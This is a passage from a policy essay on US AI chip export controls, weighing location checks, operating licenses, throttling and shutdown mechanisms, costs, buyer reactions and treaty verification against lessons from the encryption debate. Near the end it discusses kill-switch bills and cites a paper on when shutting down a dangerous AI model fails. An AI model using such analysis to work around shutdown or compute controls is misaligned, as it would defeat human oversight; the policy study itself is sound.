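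There is no procedure for stopping a chip because no such control exists. The amendment doesn't provide for notifying owners or hearing their appeals, which is defensible because it doesn't order anyone to stop a chip. The existing export rules would be a poor model for one. Commerce can revoke an export license without notice, and in urgent cases it can bar a company from receiving American goods for 180 days before hearing its side. Those powers are tolerable for goods that haven't shipped, but if officials applied them to running chips, the owner of a hospital's computing service could learn about the order only when the service failed.

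A better precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Citing national security, the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court left his judgment about the danger in place but held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to respond. The ruling concerned property in the United States, so a chip owner in Malaysia couldn't count on it.

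A statute could let every owner see the evidence against him, answer it, and have a judge or independent panel decide, all without much delay. If a license lasts 30 days, the issuer could send its evidence on the first day, the owner could answer by the fourteenth, and the judge or panel could decide by the twenty-fifth. The chips would run normally until then. This would give a smuggler another month with the chips, but he would probably have had them for much longer already.

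### Who would the controls treat unfairly?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group wrote its equity principle with American police conduct in mind. Categories such as race and class don't fit well when the check is on a company's rack of processors. Disparities between countries, between large and small firms, and between companies and universities matter more here.

Export controls are partly meant to treat countries unequally. The June amendment lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, depending on national security, "foreign policy objectives", and the risk of diversion. The risk of diversion is a good reason to treat buyers differently. Foreign policy is a more doubtful one, because an official could make checks stricter for a country over an unrelated dispute with Washington.

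Even a fair use of risk can disadvantage honest owners. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 chips, and a check catches 90% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In one country smugglers have diverted 10% of the chips, so the check flags 900 diverted chips and 90 others, and about 91% of its alerts are right. In the other they have diverted 0.5%, so it flags 45 diverted chips and about 100 others, and only 31% of its alerts are right. It would make sense for inspectors to visit the first country sooner. But an honest owner whose chips are flagged there has done nothing different from one in the second country, and officials will be much less inclined to believe him. Police profiling raises the same problem, because a group's record counts against a person who did not create it. A fair rule could let the risk in a country decide how often inspectors visit, but require the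 same evidence everywhere before anyone loses chips.

Size also affects who is checked and how easily they can respond. Under the June amendment, American companies can certify their own chips, while a foreign firm has to convince Commerce that it is reliable or accept audits or signal checks. Eastland reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement covers only specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States, so a small provider in Jakarta has to run the tracking software and the largest American cloud companies don't. There is an argument for this, since smugglers have used small intermediaries and some routes to China have run through universities. But a university with 64 chips and no compliance office would find it harder to explain a failed check than a company with a legal department.

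Race becomes an issue again when cloud providers check their customers. A provider that has to keep out Chinese AI firms may start refusing people with Chinese names or Chinese degrees, because refusing a customer costs it less than a violation. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage, in 2022, partly because it had created a perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently. The Carnegie wording should therefore stay as it is for customer checks. An overseer would need to know how many customers each provider refused and how many of those customers successfully complained.

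### When other agencies want the same power

In the local policing scenario, the Carnegie group asked whether local forces would have the expertise, how easily they would get legal authority, and whether a central office or each department would run and audit the system.

Intelligence services and tax authorities are likely to want Commerce's record of data center chip locations, as are allied governments that want to know where their own companies' chips have gone. Local police have little use for it. Each of the interested agencies could have a reasonable purpose, but each extra copy would be another place for the record to leak. The easiest way to limit this risk is to keep one copy and let other agencies query it, for example to learn whether a particular company has chips in a particular country. Every query would then be recorded in one log.

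Conversations with hosted models are different because local police would have a use for them. A detective investigating an assault, for example, would want to know what the suspect asked a chatbot that week. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and if each made one request a month, the companies hosting the models would receive 216,000 a year. All of the Carnegie group's questions about local policing apply here as written, including the one about racial inequities.

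### How a location check could grow

Each chip control has a gap that the next one would fill, which gives governments a reason to keep adding controls. People who fear a "slippery slope" often leave out reasons like this.

1. A location check shows that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it.
2. Officials therefore ask cloud companies to identify their customers.
3. A customer can be a shell company, so officials ask what it is computing.
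4. A workload report shows a forbidden training run, and officials want to be able to stop it.

An honest official could recommend every step, and the second has already begun with the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to the bill on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers. The aim has widened from where chips are to who uses them, and enforcing it will take more than knowing the chips' locations.

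The Chip Security Act has become narrower on paper. The 2025 text would have had Commerce study extra mechanisms to serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that Commerce considered appropriate. The June amendment dropped the study of workload verification and replaced that broad purpose with narrower ones, such as detecting diversion and monitoring smuggling intermediaries. But it kept a clause that lets Commerce study any other method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and workload verification is such a method. The new purposes also include ensuring "technology leadership", which could justify many other mechanisms.

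Four safeguards could hold the expansion back, and the June amendment has parts of some of them.

**A sunset clause** makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. The June amendment has no such clause. It requires a report to Congress after two years and then annually for three more. If the president signed it at the end of 2026, the last report would be due at the end of 2031, and the checks would continue after that with no further reports required. A sunset clause is a weak barrier, since Congress can keep renewing the law, as it did with the Section 702 surveillance program in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But each renewal forced officials to defend the program in public. A chip control needs that kind of test more than most programs do because its value declines as China makes better chips.

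**Limits in the statute** are the most useful of the four. The law could list which facts a check may collect, such as the chip's identity, the time, and whether the chip is in an approved country, and forbid using them for anything except export enforcement. Workload checks and shutdowns would then need a new act of Congress. The June amendment tells Commerce to prioritize "mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when it designs enhanced mechanisms, but that instruction doesn't forbid anything or cover the basic location check.

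**Public counts** would show whether officials are using a control more often. Federal courts have long published annual figures on wiretap orders, including the crimes involved and the resulting convictions, without naming suspects under investigation. Commerce could publish the number of chips checked, failures, inspections, confirmed diversions, and owners it wrongly suspected. The June amendment requires none of these figures. Commerce would have to give Congress a "detailed quantitative analysis" before waiving the rules for competitiveness, but not when it used the control against an owner. Officials might object that counts by country would show smugglers where the checks are weak. Publishing national totals immediately and the details a year later would mostly answer that objection.

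**Independent audit** is what the National Academies committee meant by a "robust and assured" audit mechanism. For chips, the landmark server could record every check in a log, with each entry containing a short digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later deleted or changed an entry, the fingerprints after it would no longer match. An auditor who received the latest fingerprint every day could detect the change without seeing the whole log. The auditor still couldn't see a check that was never recorded, so the chips' software would have to refuse any request without a log number.

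Export law's confidentiality rules complicate such oversight. The June amendment applies Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which keeps license applications and investigation files from the public. This protects chip owners, because competitors can't request the location of their chips, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from requesting the files. Commerce can't use the section to withhold information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, so there is a legal basis for an outside audit if someone orders one.

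An owner should also eventually learn what happened to him, as the auditability principle requires for phones. If an exporter reports to Commerce that it can't confirm a chip's location, the foreign owner might hear nothing until someone refuses his next order. Commerce could tell him about the report six months after it is made, or when any investigation ends.

### A repressive government and a hosted model

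A location check is of little use to the repressive regime in the last Carnegie scenario, and a government that controls the building where the chips are kept can seize them anyway. Monitoring of hosted models is the serious risk. Suppose a regime wants to know which of its citizens asked a foreign chatbot how to organize a strike. The Carnegie group asked what the consequences could be for someone like a human rights activist, and in this case they could include prison.

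The company stores its users' conversations, so the regime doesn't need anyone's phone. These stored conversations are even worse than the central stores of keys that the Carnegie group rejected, because anyone who gets in can read them without decrypting anything. If the company has staff in the country, the regime can threaten them. If not, it can ask the company's home government for help under a legal assistance treaty, but that process is slow and a democratic government can refuse. The regime can also require companies to store its citizens' data locally as a condition of selling there.

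The company's misuse filters are another danger. A program that flags requests for help with cyberattacks could flag requests about labor strikes if someone changed what it looks for. *Bugs in our Pockets* made the same argument about scanning phones. Companies do give in to government pressure. The National Academies committee noted that American firms had adapted products to the rules of countries where they wanted to sell, and cited Apple's removal in 2017 of apps that helped Chinese users evade censorship.

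AI regulation wouldn't be responsible for all of this, since companies already store conversations for their own reasons, and many would continue to do so without any rule. But a monitoring law would add a legal duty, so a company that wanted to delete conversations after a day, or to use protected memory so that its own staff couldn't read them, might no longer be allowed to. If a regime demanded the records of someone who had used a chatbot daily for three years, it would get all 1,095 days from a company that keeps everything and 30 days from one that deletes after a month. However, some misuse is visible only over several months, and a regulator worried about weapons would want the longer record.

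If a law requires monitoring, it could at least let companies keep only the conversations that the filters flagged, and require them to publish in general terms what the filters look for and to report how many demands each government sent. These rules would not stop a determined regime, but they would reduce what it could get and let users in that country see the risk. If companies did move to systems that they could not read, governments would soon ask for a way to read the conversations. That would be exceptional access again, and the Academies questions would apply in their original wording.

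### Which principles transfer, and which need rebuilding?

Question 8 and the principles of auditability and transparency carry over from the encryption debate with very few changes. They are easier to satisfy for chips than for phones, because an honest owner knows about the location check and the log contains nobody's messages. If the final Chip Security Act resembles the June text, it will provide the legal basis for an audit but won't require anyone to conduct one or publish the results.

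The encryption debate's question about limits also applies to chip rules, but here the limits are what facts the government may collect, what purposes the rule may serve, and when it expires. Congress has to set all of these in advance because no judge will do it later.

The authorization principle has to change, because a warrant can't govern a check that every buyer must pass. A precise statute can replace the warrant for location checks, and a neutral reviewer can replace it for customer records. Stopping a chip should still require something close to a warrant, with notice and an appeal that foreign owners can use. The equity principle needs to protect a new set of people, starting with honest owners in countries where smuggling is common. For cloud customers and chatbot users, it should protect the same groups as in the encryption debate.

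Question 3 is still the right question, but an evaluator has to ask it separately for owners, customers and users. A control that reveals nothing about a chatbot's users can still expose a customer's work or disable an owner's chips.

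## What would the controls cost, and how would buyers and foreign governments respond?

Someone has to build and pay for a control, and foreign customers have to keep buying the chips it applies to. The reworded Question 5 covers the costs, and Questions 4 and 7 cover the customers and their governments. Checking locations costs fairly little. The buyers' response matters far more and is much harder to predict.

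### What each method costs

IAPS, the research group that studied location checks in 2024, estimated that software-based timing checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years (IAPS). Software that must withstand smugglers usually costs more than its designers expect, so the actual cost could easily be several times higher.

CSET researchers compared five groups of methods for finding diverted chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and ways of locating the chip itself, including timed signals. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of the researchers' criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each of these two methods would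 cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

A result that holds in every scenario can't depend much on the numbers the researchers varied, though it could still depend on an assumption that all the scenarios share. The comparison also measures value for money, so a signal check that found half the diverted chips very cheaply would rank first, even if a regulator needed to find nearly all of them.

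| Method | What costs money | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | Software, landmark servers, following up failed checks | Best value in the simulations by CSET's researchers |
| Physical inspection | Staff and travel for every visit | Secure enough, but never better value than signals |
| Video inspection | An inspector's time | Cheaper than a visit, but easier to fake |
| Inventory software | Software and record keeping | Fails CSET's security test |
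| Operating license in new circuits | A new chip design, and an issuer that can't afford to stop | No prototype to price |

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the pictures. Much like CSET, it suggests checking signals first and sending an inspector when something looks wrong.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows the scale of the cost. Suppose American companies export a million chips a year to 2,000 data centers, and inspecting one data center costs $10,000. Visiting every site once would cost $20 million, or $20 per chip. If signal checks instead cost ten times the IAPS estimate, or $10 million, spread over three years, and inspectors visited only the 100 sites that failed each year, the total would be about $4.3 million a year, or just over $4 per chip. Either method would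 cost at most 0.05% of the price of a $40,000 chip.

Those million chips would bring in $40 billion. If the check drove away only 1% of buyers, American companies would lose $400 million in sales, twenty times the cost of the inspections. Legislators who compared methods by price alone would leave out this larger loss.

### Who pays?

The official cost estimate covers only the government's share. The CBO expects the Commerce Department's export bureau to need 10 more employees under the Chip Security Act, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The CBO doesn't list visiting data centers or following up failed checks among their tasks. In the earlier example of a check on a million chips, 27,800 failed, which would be 2,780 for each new employee, although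 many of the failures would be at the same sites.

In the same estimate, the CBO projects that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. This figure leaves out most of chipmakers' costs. An exporter has no right to a license, so the CBO doesn't count license conditions as a mandate. It counts only the duty of other companies in the supply chain to give Commerce information when asked, which it expects to cost little.

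Congress divided the costs of CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, by date. The government would pay for changes to equipment that a carrier had installed by January 1, 1995. If a carrier asked for the money and the government refused, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or made major changes to it. Carriers generally paid to make newer equipment comply, unless they could convince federal regulators that compliance was not reasonably achievable.

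This arrangement put some pressure on the government to decide which old switches were worth the money. The drafts of the Chip Security Act create no such pressure because they leave exporters to pay. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, on file with the House Rules Committee, would have Commerce analyze the costs and develop "incentives" for companies to adopt the mechanisms. That could lead to a subsidy, but the amendment doesn't guarantee one, and the cost analysis would come after Congress had voted.

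The lack of reimbursement seems acceptable for location checks, because a company that sells a chip for $40,000 can afford $20. For operating licenses, something like CALEA's reimbursement would make sense. If the new circuits added $50 million to the cost of designing a chip, a company that sold a million chips would pay $50 for each, but a start-up that sold 5,000 would pay $10,000 for each and might never launch its product.

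Tech Policy Press also objects that the controls would be unfair, because responsible American companies would bear the compliance costs while smugglers avoided them. Most rules against smuggling have this problem. It is a good reason to keep the checks cheap, but only a weak argument against having them.

### How buyers have reacted so far

The Clipper Chip failed in the market. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The government had not made Clipper compulsory, and buyers could easily choose another phone.

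AI chip buyers have much less choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg, cloud companies in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, who get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia used its scarce chips as leverage, and its wider requirement of November 30 went further. It is too early to say how many customers will resent this enough to leave. But Nvidia knows its customers better than any legislator does, and it evidently judged that it could impose tracking without losing many of them.

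The industry's warnings, by contrast, are about location checks that a government orders. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a legal mandate would make Washington seem to be taking control of American AI technology and raise doubts about its security and privacy. The chip could send the same signal whether the check is voluntary or required. A buyer might still reasonably care who can demand the records, because a company's promise to keep them private means less if the law requires it to hand them over.

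Buyers also have to consider that, without a public check, governments may track chips secretly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the companies whose shipments were involved. An honest buyer would probably prefer a documented check to a hidden device.

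### China's questions about the H20

The best-known objection by a buyer to possible controls came from China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip related to the H100, to comply with American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for it anyway, and sales stopped. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

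On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It cited American legislators who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Transformer reports that the Chip Security Act appears to have fueled these concerns. Nvidia answered with Reber's post denying any backdoors.

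Washington gave people more reason to doubt the denial. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing software and physical changes to chips for tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. The Reuters report on hidden trackers followed in mid-August. Those trackers were in the shipments rather than the chips, but that would have done little to reassure a Chinese official.

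On August 10 a social media account linked to Chinese state television called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Bloomberg then reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government-related or national security work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the three months to April 2025 to about $50 million in the three months to October, after the summons.

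Much of that 99% drop has explanations other than the fear of backdoors. Sales to Chinese customers had already fallen to zero in the three months to July, before the summons, because of the American license requirement. When Washington began granting licenses, it wanted 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's sales of AI chips in China, and both companies agreed (CSET). At the end of August, Nvidia still had not shipped any chips under the new licenses, and the government had not published a rule to put the deal into effect. In November, Nvidia blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

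China also had an older reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. In September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, to help domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. A year later the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. According to that report, officials had concluded that Chinese processors were now about as good as the American ones China could legally buy.

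China's next move is the strongest evidence that fear of backdoors was not the main cause. In January 2026 Beijing let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, so a hidden function in one would probably be in the other. But the H200 is much more powerful, and Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI against the growth of its own industry. In the three months to October 2026, after a House committee had approved the tracking bill, Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips in China, Eastland reports. During Jensen Huang's brief absence, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200s.

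If Chinese officials had believed that Nvidia could switch off its chips, they probably would not have let their biggest companies buy better ones six months later. They may have been sincerely worried about government and military systems, where the guidance was reportedly strictest. But Beijing seems to have used the backdoor charge mostly to justify a policy it already had. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the H200 sales helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not change China's push to build its own AI industry. So dropping the tracking bill would probably not win back the Chinese market.

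We can also learn little from the case about Malaysia, Brazil or Poland, which have no equivalent of Huawei to protect. A government there that complained about backdoors would be giving up computing power it couldn't easily replace, so its complaint should be taken more seriously than China's.

### How soon could buyers do without American chips?

In the 2016 survey that the National Academies cited, most encryption products were already foreign and a third were open source. The Academies' committee pointed out that two people created Signal, a messaging app that experts consider secure. It added that most users accept a product's default settings, so even an easy substitute would not attract everyone.

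Two people can't build a chip factory. TSMC alone made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS. A Malaysian cloud company that disliked location checks couldn't avoid them by switching to AMD, which is also American and would have to follow the same rule.

Huawei is the main alternative supplier. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter controls, compares Huawei's output of 200,000 AI chips a year with Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s. The comparison doesn't account for differences in quality, but it implies that Huawei could meet only about a ninth of that demand. Even if Huawei tripled its output, as Chinese manufacturers reportedly planned in 2025, it could meet only a third. It would therefore have few chips to spare for dissatisfied buyers in countries such as Malaysia.

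Sales are better evidence of Chinese demand for American chips than announcements are. At the pace of the three months to October 2026, Chinese companies would spend $9.6 billion a year on American chips that are a generation or more behind the best. They would not buy them if Huawei offered enough chips of similar quality. The gap between Chinese and American chips is evidently narrowing in the weaker classes, given what regulators reportedly concluded about the RTX Pro 6000D.

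Buyers can also get by with fewer advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and smaller, specialized models have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This also affects sales, because a hospital that can run a small model on ordinary hardware doesn't need to accept any check.

Buyers switching to other products would therefore weaken a chip control much more slowly than they weakened encryption mandates. A location check could probably run for several years before many buyers outside China had a realistic alternative. An off-switch would give them a far stronger reason to look for one, and might well persuade governments to fund alternatives that make no commercial sense.

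### Would the checks lose sales or allow more?

In June 2026 six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote to the leaders of Congress in support of the Chip Security Act. They predicted that the bill would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage trust in American chips.

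Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which would probably gain business from a mandate, while the association speaks for the companies that would have to comply. The association is concerned that buyers who can already get chips might leave, while the tracking companies are thinking of buyers whom Washington now refuses or delays because it fears that their chips will end up in China.

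The net effect depends on the sizes of the two groups. Suppose exporters sell 1,000,000 chips a year to buyers whom Washington trusts, and officials refuse the sale of another 100,000 for fear of diversion. If the checks led officials to approve half of the refused sales, exporters would sell 50,000 more chips. They would sell more overall unless the checks also reduced existing sales by more than 5%. With few alternatives on the market, a location check seems unlikely to cause a loss that large, but an off-switch might.

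There is some precedent for giving foreign buyers easier access to chips if they accept checks. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal, notes that the Commerce Department made one kind of advance approval for foreign data centers depend on whether the operator could verify, for example with timed signals, that its chips had not left the country. The proposal says this kind of condition would keep markets open without additional government spending. That is optimistic, because someone has to read the results. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the wider rule containing this condition, so there was little chance to see whether the condition increased sales.

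GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, offer another precedent. The US Treasury recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and companies that failed to keep them out have paid billions of dollars in fines. Customers have not abandoned American financial services as a result. But a bank checks where a customer logs in from, whereas a chip control would check equipment the buyer owns, which DQIndia says will worry people.

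The tracking companies' prediction of extra sales depends on officials approving them. A location check can make it safer to approve a sale, but the drafts don't oblige Commerce to approve any. The CBO expects the bill to lead Commerce to deny more license applications. Policy has also been tightening. Commerce moved in May to stop sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress wants the extra sales, it could set a deadline for decisions on buyers who pass the checks, or require Commerce to explain each refusal. Without a rule like these, foreign buyers would bear the burden of the checks and might get nothing in return.

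### What if other governments do the same?

In the Carnegie list's border scenario, an officer takes a traveler's phone. Data center chips rarely travel after delivery, so the equivalent for them is a customs office holding a shipment or a host government entering the data center. A host government can already see where the chips are, so it might be more interested in the landmark servers, which a worldwide system would need in many countries. It could seize a server, order the operator to hand over the records, or let the system work only if its own agencies received a copy of them.

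The National Academies committee expected an American access mandate to encourage other countries to demand access too, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules. With chips, several governments could claim authority over the same device. Suppose an American company designs a chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur rents it to a French customer. The United States can claim authority over the design, Taiwan over the factory, and Malaysia over the data center. China could also require a location check on every Huawei chip sold abroad and have the results sent to Beijing.

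Location checks could still work fairly well if other governments copied them. Answering signals from three governments takes a chip hardly more work than answering one, and the main harm is that three sets of records could leak. Operating licenses would work much less well, because each one adds another way for the chip to stop working. If a chip needed valid licenses from three governments, and late renewals left each license invalid 1% of the time, the chip would be out of action about 3% of the time, or 11 days a year. Any of the three governments could also disable the chip deliberately during a trade dispute. The US government would find operating licenses much less attractive if American companies abroad had to accept Malaysian ones.

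American legislators would almost certainly not let a Chinese chip in a Virginia data center report its position to Beijing, even if the software were public and the signal contained only an identity and a time. The June amendment exempts chips in the United States, so no American owner would have to accept what it requires of foreign owners. Foreign governments will notice this, and "it's only a location signal" will not satisfy them unless Washington would accept the same signal from other countries' chips.

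The committee suggested that some foreign customers might accept escrowed keys if the keys stayed in their own country. The equivalent for chips would be for a local body to run a landmark server and tell Commerce only whether a chip is still in the approved country. The idea suits chips better than it suited phones, because storing phone keys locally would have given repressive governments access to their citizens' messages, while local landmark servers would give them little they don't already have. However, a government that profits from smuggling could falsify the results.

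Washington's allies may also resist for reasons unrelated to tracking. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines for printing advanced chips, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, another part of the defense package, would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies about chipmaking equipment and would then impose controls on foreign companies anyway. A government overruled in this way would be less willing to host landmark servers.

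### How well do Questions 4, 5 and 7 transfer?

Question 5 applies to chip and model controls almost word for word, including its warning about who pays. It should also cover the cost of following up failed checks. An official estimate can easily miss this cost because, in the encryption debate, the cost of unlocking phones falls on the police and the manufacturer, who know they have to budget for it.

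Question 4 needs a larger change. The committee considered sales that American companies might lose, because nobody expected a phone with a government key in it to open new markets. A chip with a location check might open them, so evaluators have to estimate the sales it would allow and check whether the law obliges officials to allow them.

Question 7 needs adapting for chips because a competitor still has to build the foreign substitutes, which the encryption debate treated as something users already had. The question becomes how many years remain before substitutes exist, and whether the control itself would shorten that time. The committee's concern about imitation applies unchanged.

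## What must be asked of AI controls that was never asked about encryption?

An evaluator could answer all eight reworded questions carefully and still approve a control that shuts down a hospital or arrives years too late. Six such concerns might call for additional questions. A concern needs its own question only if a careful evaluator using the Academies list would miss it. Otherwise, adding a clause to an existing question is enough and keeps the list short.

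### Stopping the wrong machine

Exceptional access goes wrong when the wrong person reads someone's data, whereas an off-switch can fail by stopping a legitimate data center, harming patients, bank customers or an allied army that never dealt with the license issuer.

Senator Rand Paul raised this concern in September 2026, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His fellow Republican John Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States, with the companies deciding when to use it. Paul blocked the request by objecting, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Kennedy's bill covered advanced models, not medical software, but a hospital's software could easily depend on such a model.

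Nobody has operated an off-switch on data center chips at scale, so there is no record of wrongful shutdowns, and the best evidence comes from the designers. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that flaws in his security blocks could stop legitimate use, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys would disable the chips permanently. He recommends storing several encrypted backups of the keys far apart and issuing licenses that last for days, which would give engineers time to repair a broken connection.

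Ma and Forzani (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026) object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. They propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its fast on-chip memory. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, the strongest restrictions cut performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. They call the method selective because it slows some kinds of computation much more than others. However, a hospital's language model performs the same kinds of computation as a smuggler's, so the method can't distinguish them. If the hospital's chip is throttled by mistake, its service slows down instead of stopping.

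Wrongful shutdowns deserve their own question: what depends on the device, how long can people manage without it, and who can turn it back on? The National Academies committee's Question 2 would cover them if "security" included keeping machines running, as it usually does for engineers, but the committee's examples are about people getting at data. Question 8 covers whether overseers would detect unintended harm, but not how anyone would undo it. The committee came closest outside its eight questions, when it asked whether foreign visitors' noncompliant phones must be "disabled at the border".

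### Acting before the harm

The police usually want a phone's contents after a crime, and the evidence is often still there a month later. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run has to act before the run ends, because afterward the developer has the weights and can copy them.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), such an order would help only if people identify the danger in time, the danger is confined to machines they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. The paper describes shutdown as a useful safeguard for a model on known machines, but one that can't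 reverse what other people and systems have already done with the model's output.

Speed also conflicts with fairness. The procedure suggested earlier for license holders, with notice, a reply and a decision by the twenty-fifth day, would be too slow to stop a run in progress. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If officials became suspicious after six days, the run would end long before a decision was due.

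Slowing the cluster during the hearing would give both sides more of what they need. With an 80% cut, the remaining six days of work would take 30. The developer would lose time but keep the work already done, and could resume at full speed if it won the case. The 80% figure comes from simulations of running models, not training them, so someone would first have to show that the cut works as well on training.

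The encryption debate already deals with prevention to some extent, since intelligence agencies read messages partly to stop attacks and Question 1 covers timeliness. But the debate lacks a standard of evidence for preventive action. A judge who signs a search warrant can ask what the suspect has probably done, while an official who stops a training run relies on a forecast. Question 1 should therefore also cover how late is too late to act and how strong the evidence must be by then.

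### When each government suspects the other

The encryption proposals involved a government checking a population, but in a treaty limiting AI development, governments would check each other, and each would have reason to cheat.

A signed message from an American chip would not settle the matter. An American company makes the chip and vouches for its key, so China could suspect a hidden function, and the United States could suspect that Chinese engineers had altered the chip after delivery. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

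- security features built into the chips
- devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence work

The aim is to check that a country's declared computing was what it claimed, and that it has no undeclared computing. If a country cheated and defeated the sensors, an engineer might still report it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the three technical sources will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The other sources need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can threaten its own employees.

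Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic because they think inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now and well suited to a treaty. These assessments seem right for declared data centers, but rivals would have to admit each other's inspectors to some of their most secret buildings.

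Enforcement is harder still because quorum authorization, which keeps any single party from acting alone, works badly between two rivals. If both governments had to approve a shutdown, a cheater could veto its own punishment. If both had to approve every license renewal, either could stop the other's data centers by refusing. Adding neutral countries would help only if both rivals trusted them with that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids the problem because, as Ansari notes, it cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility. It reports what it finds, and governments decide what to do. An AI treaty could similarly separate verification from the power to shut down data centers.

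Question 7 covers how other countries would react to an American measure, and Question 8 covers whether someone can oversee it. Neither covers whether a rival would believe the result. That requires asking separately whether each party could verify the evidence itself, without learning the other's secrets or depending on the other's equipment.

### Choosing a function before its rule

An encryption mandate could reach many phones through a software update, but a function built into a chip's circuits takes years to design and spread. If legislators wait until they know which rule they need, the chips in use by then won't be able to enforce it.

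O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research can't be purely reactive and should give governments tools that they may choose not to use. Every year of delay also adds to the stock of chips without the function. Ansari's estimates suggest there may be little time. The concentration of chipmaking that lets a few governments impose such a function could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. Circuits begun in 2027 would become widespread only between 2032 and 2035.

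The spread could be faster for some purposes. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the function, chips without it would provide half the computing power after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and about 4% after four years. A rule aimed at the largest new training runs might therefore start to work within two years of the first sales, but one aimed at every smuggled chip would take much longer.

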